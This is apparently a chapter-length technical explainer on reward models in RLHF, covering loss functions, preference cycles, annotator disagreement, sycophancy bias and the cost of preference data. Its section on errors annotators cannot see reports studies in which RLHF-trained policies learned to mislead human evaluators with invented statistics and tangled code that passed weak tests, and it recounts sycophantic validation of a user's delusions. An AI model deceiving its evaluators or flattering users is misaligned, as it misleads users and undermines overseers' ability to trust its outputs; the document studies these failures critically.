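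Averaging also prevents long rankings from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it produces 36 pairs instead of 6. At the start of training, when all nine scores are about equal, each pair pushes the preferred response's score up and the other's down, both with a gradient of about 0.5. The top response is preferred in all eight of its pairs, so averaging over the 36 pairs gives it an upward push of 8 × 0.5 / 36 ≈ 0.11. The bottom response gets an equal push downward. The middle response is preferred in four pairs and rejected in four, so its score stays about the same.

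### What the scores leave open

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore doesn't change the preference probabilities or the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that, for any function c of the prompt x, the scores r(x, y) and r(x, y) + c(x) give the same preference probabilities.

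Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable without some further assumption. If a reward model gives a poem 3.1 and a tax calculation 1.7, no annotator's choice supports the conclusion that the poem is better. The two scores are not arbitrary, since the same network computes both, but any relation between them comes from the network rather than the comparisons. A developer who discards every response that scores below 2, whatever the prompt, relies on that relation.

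In reinforcement learning, the unknown constants don't change which policy is best, because each one adds the same amount to the reward for every response to a prompt. But a large constant would make training noisy, because the rewards for that prompt would all be very high or all very low. Training algorithms therefore subtract an estimate of the expected reward for the prompt. Proximal policy optimization gets this estimate from its value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average score, which cancels the constant exactly.

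Comparisons between responses to different prompts could determine the constants that same-prompt comparisons leave unknown in each prompt's rewards. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, found that such pairs can train better reward models than pairs from the same prompt. But they are hard for people to judge, because a person would have to decide, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a tax calculation answers a different one.

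Sun and Shen also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so the Bradley–Terry model is sufficient but not necessary. An ordinary classifier that predicts whether a response won its comparison can supply the scores instead. Correct ranking is enough for best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-scoring response. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the earlier example with two responses and β = 1, the policy chose the better response about 73% of the time when the gap was 1, and would choose it about 88% of the time if the gap were 2.

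Developers usually normalize the reward model's scores before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted one constant from every score so that the annotators' own example responses averaged 0. A positive average then means that the policy scores above those examples, and the value function predicts numbers of a convenient size. Subtracting a constant does not change the differences between prompts. In earlier experiments, Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores to a variance of 1. Unlike shifting, rescaling changes what the policy learns, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β.

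### Other losses

The standard loss ignores how strongly an annotator preferred a response. Meta used this information for Llama 2 by subtracting a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

Subtracting a margin of 1 from the earlier gap of 0.8 gives -0.2, as if the preferred response had scored 0.2 lower than the other, so the push rises from 0.31 to 0.55. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw diminishing improvements after scaling.

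Wang and colleagues proposed multiplying the loss by m instead, which amounts to showing the model a "much better" comparison three times and a "slightly better" one once. When the scores are already far apart, this widens the gap less than the margin loss does. At a gap of 5 with m = 3, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.12 for the margin loss and 0.02 for the scaled loss. Using a margin requires assuming that a strong preference means a wide gap, while scaling requires only that strong preferences should count for more in training.

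A reward model can also be trained by regression, where the network predicts the rating that annotators gave a single response and the loss is the squared error. A rating of 4 is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt, so if annotators use the ratings consistently, regression also fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt.

These losses need different kinds of labels, so researchers had seldom compared them fairly. HelpSteer2-Preference made a fair test possible because it has both ratings and direct comparisons for the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

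| Loss | Formula | RewardBench score | Score when training starts from the regression model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −ln σ(gap) | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | −ln σ(gap − m) | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | −m ln σ(gap) | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness | (prediction − mark)² | 93.0 | |

Training on marks first and comparisons afterwards worked best, perhaps because the two kinds of label contain somewhat different information. But the scores in the first column span only 1.5 points, which is weak evidence for choosing one loss over another. The training data matter much more. On RewardBench's hardest chat questions, Llama 3 70B scored at most 60% when trained on Anthropic's 2022 comparisons or the first HelpSteer, and over 80% when trained on HelpSteer2.

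Rankings have a loss of their own, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For responses A, B and C with scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

e^1.2 / (e^1.2 + e^0.4 + e^0) × e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^0) = 0.57 × 0.60 = 0.34

and the loss is −ln 0.34 = 1.07. With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model again. A ranking of nine counts as eight successive choices instead of 36 comparisons, so the formula does not treat comparisons that follow from one another as separate evidence. The open chat model Starling used a reward model of this kind, but most developers have kept to pairs.

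### Reward models that write a judgment first

A standard reward model processes a response in one pass and outputs a number. A generative reward model keeps the language model's output layer and generates a written assessment, and a program extracts a score or verdict from it. The simplest version is an off-the-shelf language model prompted to judge responses.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a generative reward model at the Chinese company DeepSeek. Given a prompt and any number of responses, the model writes criteria suited to the prompt, critiques each response against them, and scores each from 1 to 10. It is trained by reinforcement learning on existing comparisons, receiving a reward of 1 when it gives its highest score to the response marked best in the data, and −1 otherwise. Repeating the judgment can also help,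 because a generative model writes a different assessment each time it is sampled, while a standard reward model always returns the same number for the same response. The scores from several assessments can be added up, so 7, 8 and 6 make 21 out of 30, which is a finer scale than a single score out of 10.

Writing a reason before the verdict does not automatically improve the verdict. Wang and colleagues used the explanations in HelpSteer2-Preference to train a model to write a reason before naming the better response. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a similar model that named only the winner and 91.5 for one trained with the standard loss. Newer models mostly learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct verdicts, rather than by imitating human explanations.

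*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes BR-RM, an Nvidia reward model built on Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It reads a prompt with two responses, picks a few of nine possible criteria (such as factual accuracy or safety) and notes possible problems. It then rereads the responses with those problems in mind and names the better one. The larger version averaged 84.2% on three benchmarks, 5.4 points more than the best standard reward model in the comparison, which has 70 billion parameters.

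BR-RM requires much more computation. On two H100 processors, it took 15.9 seconds per comparison, while the 70-billion-parameter model took 0.25 seconds and a standard 7-billion-parameter model took 0.015 seconds. Judging each of InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes once, one after another, would take BR-RM 47 days and the 70-billion-parameter model about 18 hours. Developers can run many judgments in parallel, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the computation.

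It is also unclear how much of the 5.4 points comes from the writing. The standard model led on RewardBench by 95.1% to 92.1%. BR-RM's advantage came mostly from RM-Bench, a test of subtle errors, where it led by 85.9% to 70.9%. But the models had different starting points and training data, and BR-RM's data included HelpSteer3. A standard Bradley–Terry model that Wang and colleagues trained on part of HelpSteer3-Preference had already reached 82.4% on RM-Bench. *RLBFF* (2025) reports 83.6% for a model that also takes a criterion from the user, such as whether the response is concise, and answers with a single token in under a tenth of a second. BR-RM leads those two models by only about two or three points. That gain may still justify the writing when a developer is labeling a dataset once, but it is harder to justify for every response in a long training run.

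### When a single scale fails

The Bradley–Terry model places all responses to a prompt on one scale and assumes that everyone shares it. Preferences must then be transitive, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. The model also predicts how strong that preference is. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, because the gaps between their scores add up.

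The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the randomness in people's choices depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. An annotator can be pictured as perceiving each score with some random error and picking the response whose score seems higher. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the model in a similar way, as a special case of a model in which each response has a probability distribution over scores. For this to give the Bradley–Terry model, the errors must follow a particular distribution and be independent, but they are not independent when two responses are nearly the same.

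Suppose annotators choose essays A and B equally often, and a copy of A has one spelling mistake corrected. Nearly everyone who compares the copy with the original will see that the copy is better, so it might win 95% of the time, which requires a score gap of 2.9. The model must then predict that the copy also beats B 95% of the time, but correcting one spelling mistake would hardly affect the choice between two quite different essays.

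Cyclic preferences are a more basic problem because no set of scores can represent them. An annotator might prefer response A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is clearer, and C to A because it is more complete. If these preferences are equally strong, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Majority preferences can also form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent.

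A model that reads both responses together can represent cycles, but it has to read every pair. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, while a standard reward model needs only 16 readings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a way to keep the cost at one reading per response. Their general preference model gives each response a vector instead of a number. With vectors (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the gap in the logistic formula becomes

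s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses changes the sign of s, as it should. If the vectors for A, B and C have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, s is 0.87 for A against B, B against C and C against A, so the first response in each pair wins with a probability of 70%. If the second entry of every vector is 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Longer vectors can represent more complicated patterns.

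On comparisons that the researchers had constructed to form cycles, the general preference model predicted 100% correctly, and a Bradley–Terry model between 50% and 63%. On the ordinary comparisons in RewardBench, the general preference model scored 82.3 against the Bradley–Terry model's 74.9 with 2 billion parameters, but only 91.9 against 90.6 with 8 billion. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, repeated the 8-billion-parameter comparison on a harder benchmark, RewardBench 2, and both models scored 70.1. Because vectors alone can fail to represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, they added an ordinary score to the vectors and reached 71.0.

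These small gains do not prove that cycles are rare, because benchmarks of this kind have known right answers and so contain few if any cycles. Training a policy is a more relevant test, and its results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of 2-billion-parameter preference model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge their responses against its own. After three rounds with one training method, the policy from the general model won 45.6% of the time and the policy from the Bradley–Terry model 42.1%. But the general model's policy wrote longer responses, and after a correction for length its win rate was lower, at 36.1% compared with 40.0%.

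Giving up the single scale also complicates the goal of training. When preferences form a cycle, there is no best response for the policy to learn, because every response loses to another. Researchers therefore look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. For the three responses above, that policy chooses each one a third of the time.

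## What annotators' choices measure

A reward model can learn only what the labels contain, and annotators often disagree. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues found that annotators agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, hired without a screening test and not used to produce training data, agreed on 77.3%, so screening did not obviously increase agreement. Researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project agreed with one another at a similar rate, about 73% of the time.

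Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether their reward models were learning only the habits of particular annotators. They divided the annotators into five groups, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. Most of what the models learned therefore holds for other annotators, at least those OpenAI had selected and trained in the same way.

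### The best possible accuracy

Whether 72.4% is a good result depends on how well any model could do. Suppose that annotators label independently and come from one population, and that a share p of them prefers the more popular response in a pair. The best prediction for a single label is always the popular response, which is right with probability p. Two annotators agree if both pick the popular response or both pick the other one:

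agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If every pair is equally contested, an agreement of 0.726 requires p = 0.836, so a perfect reward model would reach about 84%.

But annotators would also agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous on 45.2% of pairs and chose at random on the other 54.8%, because they would agree on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the rest. A perfect reward model would match their choices at the same rate, so the highest accuracy a reward model could reach would be 72.6%.

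These two cases are the extremes. Writing m = 2p − 1 for the majority's margin on a pair gives

agreement = (1 + average of m²) / 2

best accuracy = (1 + average of m) / 2

Since m lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of m² (0.452 here) and at most the square root of that (0.672). The ceiling is therefore between 72.6% and 83.6%, and InstructGPT's reward model was anywhere from almost at the ceiling to about 11 points below it. A team can't work out the gap from the agreement rate alone. It needs several labels on each pair to see how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

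A reward model can also predict annotators better than another person does. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their annotators on about 63% of comparisons, but a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicts about 72% of the labels, according to Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. A second person adds their own lapses and tastes, while a model that has learned from many people comes closer to the popular choice. (The researchers may also have been applying different standards.)

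This arithmetic doesn't depend on which response is better. If all annotators make the same mistakes, they agree perfectly and the ceiling is 100%.

### Slips and differences in values

A label can be "wrong" because the annotator misread something or clicked the wrong button, wanted something other people don't, had no opinion but answered anyway, or could not see an error in the response. Collecting more labels per pair helps with misreadings and misclicks, which occur in both directions and tend to cancel out. It also measures differences in values but doesn't resolve them, and it doesn't help with errors that every annotator misses.

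Random labeling errors mostly shrink the gaps between scores. If 90% of annotators prefer A to B, and a fifth of all labels then flip by accident, the labels still favor A 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time. A still scores higher than B, but the gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05, which has about the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how wrong labels affect reward models by flipping labels in Anthropic's data. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered ranking accuracy by only 0.9 points for a reward model with 86 million parameters. The average gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair was more sensitive. It halved when about 16% of labels were flipped for that model, and 33% for one with 2 billion parameters. A team that tracks only ranking accuracy could easily miss this damage. Consistent mistakes on close calls do much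 more damage than the same number of random ones. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, instead of a random 30%, the signal nearly disappeared.

Annotators rarely catch a wrong label afterwards. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses and explain each choice, but on four trials per person the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, was then shown a response that called Lucifer a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate. This suggests that asking annotators for reasons, as Nvidia did, is a weak check on whether they selected the response they meant to. It does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, since the page showed only one response and people had little reason to distrust it.

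Differences in values are harder to separate from noise, because most datasets have few labels per item. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 mostly borderline prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. People who had encountered more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. These traits explained only about 2% of the variance in ratings on their own and 7% with their interactions, whereas features of the prompts explained 27%. Disagreement about harm is therefore partly systematic, but an annotator's demographics only weakly predict how they will rate a given prompt.

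### Answers without a settled opinion

Survey researchers know that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political questions at different times often gave only weakly related answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data have the same problem and proposes testing annotators for consistency. An annotator with a real preference should give similar answers when the same item comes back later, when the wording or the order changes, and when other items raise the same issue.

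Few preference datasets have the same annotator judge the same item twice. PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses, contains some exact repeats. Researchers examined 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as answers with no opinion behind them, 14 as opinions formed on the spot, four as confusion about the task, and one as a real but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

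The researchers selected these 44 cases for being inconsistent, and they inferred the causes from the content, so the shares do not describe annotation in general. It is also unclear how common inconsistency is in PRISM. The reported rate is 19.9% of near-identical pairs in the main text and 54.9% in an appendix, which uses the same similarity threshold but many more pairs.

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the team compared ratings of prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs that the team judged equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for a plan to do much the same thing.

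To test whether filtering out inconsistent annotators changes majority verdicts, the researchers measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. They split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five at a time, and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 prompts was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11 (7.3%). The best-known number from this work, that filtering flips 18.6% of verdicts, seems to be the sum of these two percentages. If so, filtering flips only about 11%.

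The measure of consistency is also questionable. The prompts within a theme differ by design in how harmful they are, so someone who marks every prompt about self-harm as dangerous will look more consistent than someone who distinguishes a request for help from a request for instructions. This may be part of why the "consistent" half gave ratings 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read the difference as a sign that unstable judgments are too permissive, but filtering for consistency may select stricter people. They leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

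Having annotators label 5% of the items twice in a 10,000-label project would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget and show how often they contradict themselves. It would not reveal whether annotators disagree with each other about what "helpful" means, because each can apply their own definition consistently.

### Errors that annotators cannot see

A mistaken annotator can also be confident and consistent. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes this worse by training a policy to hide its mistakes. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Its reward came either from a reward model trained on people's evaluations of such arguments or from a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, a model wrote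 programs and received a reward for passing the two simplest unit tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

Human evaluators then judged responses from before and after RLHF. For the stories, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They approved more responses after RLHF (by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the setup), although correctness barely improved. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong responses they accepted as correct, rose sharply:

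| Setup | Wrong responses accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators spent the full three minutes on the stories both before and after RLHF, and slightly longer on the programs after it, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained policy made up more convincing evidence, including statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. Its programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

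*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on the story results. They found that the training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story text. So the policy usually could not find the right answer and the reward model could not recognize it, which left persuasiveness as the main thing for the policy to learn.

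Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup. When they kept the new model but brought back the shortened stories, accuracy barely rose above chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retest the task-specific reward model. They also did not retrain the programming model, though they found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

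The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would try to give both models the information they need. They are better evidence about what happens when nobody giving the reward can check the response, as in some real tasks, such as judging a long legal or medical argument in a few minutes. Consistent with this, Wen and colleagues found that policies trained on actual correctness misled people far less often. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also supports this reading. It reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a top satisfaction rating to over 80%, while increasing all four kinds of misleading language it measured, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

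### Biases that many annotators share

Annotators' errors are most dangerous when they consistently favor the same trait, because a reward model can learn to reward that trait. The most familiar example is length. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) concludes from experiments on three datasets that RLHF depends to a surprising extent on making responses longer. Longer responses often contain more useful material, so preferring them is not always a mistake, but a reward model also relies on length when the labels provide little other information. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were flipped, which removed all information about preference. Developers have several ways to correct for length.

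Confidence probably has a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people approved flawed responses because they sounded assertive. Their own evaluators, for example, trusted invented statistics.

Sharma and colleagues more carefully measured the bias toward agreeing with the user. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as good as the large reward model. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Annotators also favored truthful responses, other things being equal.

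No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, but training a policy can greatly amplify a preference this small. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a score gap of 0.24. If two responses differ only in this feature and are equally likely at the start, a policy trained to the optimum with InstructGPT's β of 0.02 would choose the favored one more than 99.99% of the time. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but it pushes the policy in the same direction.

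Agreement is not always a fault, because a user who says something true should be told so. To examine when it is a fault, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Meta, 2026), used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and to place each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They then counted how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

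| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference | Difference for valid factual claims | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2022 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In Anthropic's data, much of the preference for agreement seems justified. Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because its voters, who were judging responses to their own messages, favored validation most when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries and worked on a project about differing values, shows almost no preference for agreement. How the preferences were collected may not explain the whole difference, since the datasets also contain different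 prompts and responses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even justified agreement is risky, because a reward model trained on many valid claims may learn to reward agreement in general. The result can be an assistant like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, which, as Lambert recounts, encouraged a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

### Averaging a divided population

Even careful, honest labels cause problems when annotators want different things. Suppose 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like gentle ones. Response A is blunt, B is gentle, and C is direct but considerate. The majority ranks them A, C, B, and the minority ranks them B, C, A. A beats C, C beats B, and A beats B, each by 60% to 40%. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of each comparison gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0 for C and −0.27 for B.

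With a weak KL penalty, the policy learns to give A to nearly everyone. Two people in five always get the response they like least, and C, which nobody ranks last, almost disappears. The reward model also cannot distinguish this population from one in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks A slightly more often, because single labels from anonymous annotators look the same in both cases. In the second population, choosing A would do little harm to anyone.

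One option is to model each annotator separately. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes jury learning, a 2022 method that does this and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count, and in what proportion. For *PluriHarms*, Li and colleagues found that fitting safety models to individual annotators improved predictions of each annotator's ratings across the models and methods they tried. A policy could then give each user the kind of response they prefer. But modeling individuals takes many labels per person, and Ghafouri and colleagues object that it makes sense only if the person has stable preferences.

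A reward model can also predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. If a first choice is worth 2 points, a second choice 1 and a last choice 0, A averages 1.2, C averages 1 and B averages 0.8, so A still wins. A developer who can see both groups' scores could instead choose the response whose worst score is highest, which is C. Coyne mentions a related method that prioritizes the groups a model serves worst. These methods make the conflict visible, but the labels don't determine whether to favor the average or the worst-off group, so someone still has to decide.

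### What annotators are for

Whether a minority label is an error depends on why the designers asked for labels. The philosopher Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as a representative group, whose decision gives the designers a reason to comply even if the designers disagree.

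| Role | When a label is an error | Is agreement between annotators a sign of quality? | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have chosen differently | Yes | Whether a model should sound excited or neutral |
| Evidence about facts | The facts are otherwise | Yes, though a shared mistake also produces agreement | Whether advice on a medication dose is correct |
| Evidence about a community | It misrepresents what people there think | No | Whether repeating offensive words from songs is offensive |
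| Authority | It rests on a misunderstanding, or on no reasonable reading of the question | No | Whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy |

InstructGPT mostly fits the extension role. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they screened annotators for agreement with them. If that is the aim, a label that departs from the researchers' view is wrong, and they may overrule it. Coyne assigns Anthropic's 2022 project to the evidence role, because annotators there decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. If the question is what a community thinks, removing people for disagreeing would make that evidence worse. Authority is the hardest role to fill. A few dozen screened contractors do not qualify, because in Coyne's view annotators need to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer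 usually has to agree to be bound by their choices.

The roles also affect how developers should clean data. Nvidia's practice of discarding outlying labels is reasonable when annotators are checking whether a program works, but when they are judging offensive language, it removes minority views that the developer may have wanted to learn.

Instructions often leave annotators' role unclear. OpenAI's, for example, did not specify whether annotators should apply company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. Coyne suggests that such confusion may explain some of the low agreement in preference data, though this is untested. Coyne proposes splitting annotation by subject, with experts checking medical facts, a representative sample of people judging offensiveness, and the company deciding on tone. This would cost more, and Coyne acknowledges that it leaves open who decides how much each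 judgment counts when they conflict.

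## Why human preference data are scarce

Comparisons were cheap when the method was new. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 of them cost about $36, for five hours of work at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. Comparisons of long answers to legal questions are harder to get because few people can judge them, whereas almost anyone can judge two seconds of a video game.

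### What a comparison costs

Most developers buy comparisons from a data vendor, a company that recruits annotators and manages their work. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract, with six weeks of deliveries, at about $500,000. The cost of each usable comparison depends on the vendor's hourly charge, how long each judgment takes, how many people judge each pair, and what share of the data the developer discards.

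Figures for Mercor, a vendor in San Francisco, give a rough idea of the markup. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.46 billion a year, according to *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research site, puts Mercor's gross revenue in mid-2026 at $2 billion a year. Clients would then pay about $1.40 for every dollar paid to contractors. The estimate below assumes that clients pay $1.50 and that the team discards a third of what it receives, mostly from the early batches.

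| Assumption or result | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's pay per hour | $40 | $100 |
| Vendor's charge per hour | $60 | $150 |
| Time per judgment | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Cost per judgment | $10 | $75 |
| Cost per usable judgment | $15 | $112.50 |
| Cost per usable pair with three judges | $45 | $337.50 |
| Usable pairs from $500,000 with three judges | about 11,100 | about 1,480 |

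At $15, a comparison costs about 2,000 times as much as it did in 2017, and a dataset as large as the one Meta collected for Llama 2 would cost about $21 million. The least certain assumption is the time per judgment. If a generalist needs only two minutes, the price falls to $3. Ghafouri and colleagues used an illustrative budget of 50 cents per label, which would buy 30 seconds of the generalist's time.

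A team that can afford preference data may still not get it on time. Lambert reports that vendors favor large accounts and well-known customers, so a new team may have to wait. Buyers have to book annotators for mathematics and code weeks ahead and can't easily postpone, because vendors have already planned where those people will work next. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. A team also needs its training code and tests ready when the first batch arrives, since otherwise it can't tell the vendor what to change. Lambert thinks that millions of dollars' worth of purchased comparisons probably never contribute to a finished model.

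### Who can judge the answers

A lawyer comparing two memos on a merger has to check whether the cited cases exist and support the argument. A programmer comparing two long patches has to run them and then read them for faults the tests miss. People with the skills to make these comparisons can also earn money doing other work.

Advertised pay reflects this. In August 2026, Data Annotation, the hiring subsidiary of the vendor Surge AI, offered $25 to $50 an hour for general work and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance, according to Contrary Research. In January, Fortune (2026) found Mercor postings ranging from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts, and an average of $86 given on Mercor's website. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, Mercor's chief executive, discussed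 the $150 an hour that the company pays poets. The top rates are higher, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). These are mostly advertised rates, so they are a poor guide to monthly earnings.

Expertise can also mean knowing a culture. In 2022, Surge rechecked a Google dataset in which workers in India had labeled Reddit posts by emotion. It judged 30% of the labels to be badly wrong, such as "love" for a sarcastic post about cold McDonald's food. Surge sells more expensive labeling, so it had an interest in finding errors, but the example is convincing.

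Annotation gets harder as the policy improves. With easy prompts, more pairs of responses are near-ties. Over the 14 weekly batches collected for *Llama 2*, annotators marked a growing share of pairs as "negligibly better" or unsure as Meta's model improved. For Llama 3, Meta made the prompts more complex after each round to target the model's remaining weaknesses, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Annotators also edited some of the preferred responses to improve them, which gave a ranking of three (edited, chosen, rejected) but presumably took longer than only choosing one.

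### Why comparisons age

Preference comparisons become less useful as the policy changes and stops generating responses like the ones annotators compared, even though the preferred response in each pair is probably still the better one.

Suppose half of a model's early responses miss the point of the question. Annotators' choices will then mostly teach the reward model to recognize such responses. After some reinforcement learning, nearly every response addresses the question, and a bad response may differ from a good one only in containing an invented citation. Few of the early comparisons contain pairs that differ only in this way, so the reward model still scores each response but has little training data to indicate which score should be higher.

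Training can take a policy far from its starting point. When Stiennon and colleagues' policy was 18 nats from its starting point, the summaries it wrote were typically about 66 million (e^18) times as probable as before training.

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect directly by gathering all the comparisons at the beginning of training instead of throughout. The reward model learned only part of the true reward, and policies trained on it did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. Annotators' mistakes can't explain these results, because a program that knew the true reward supplied the labels.

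At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that they had too few comparisons between good responses. So roughly every week, they had annotators compare responses from the best current policy, added the results to the existing comparisons, and trained a new reward model and policy. Because reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses less varied, they collected comparisons from several versions of the policy at once.

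Annotators clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore compared two policies trained with the same settings. One policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 early comparisons. The other's learned from a mixture of about 15,000 early comparisons, 15,000 between responses that a reward model had selected, and 15,000 between responses from RLHF policies. Annotators again clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixture, so the benefit did not come from having more data. It may not have come entirely from fresher responses, though, since the annotators' work probably also improved over the project.

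In the same project, the final reward model's ranking accuracy was 74% on the early comparisons, 70% on the selected responses and 67% on those from RLHF policies. Accuracy fell because choosing between two good responses is harder. The decline does not measure ageing, since the model had trained on all three kinds of data.

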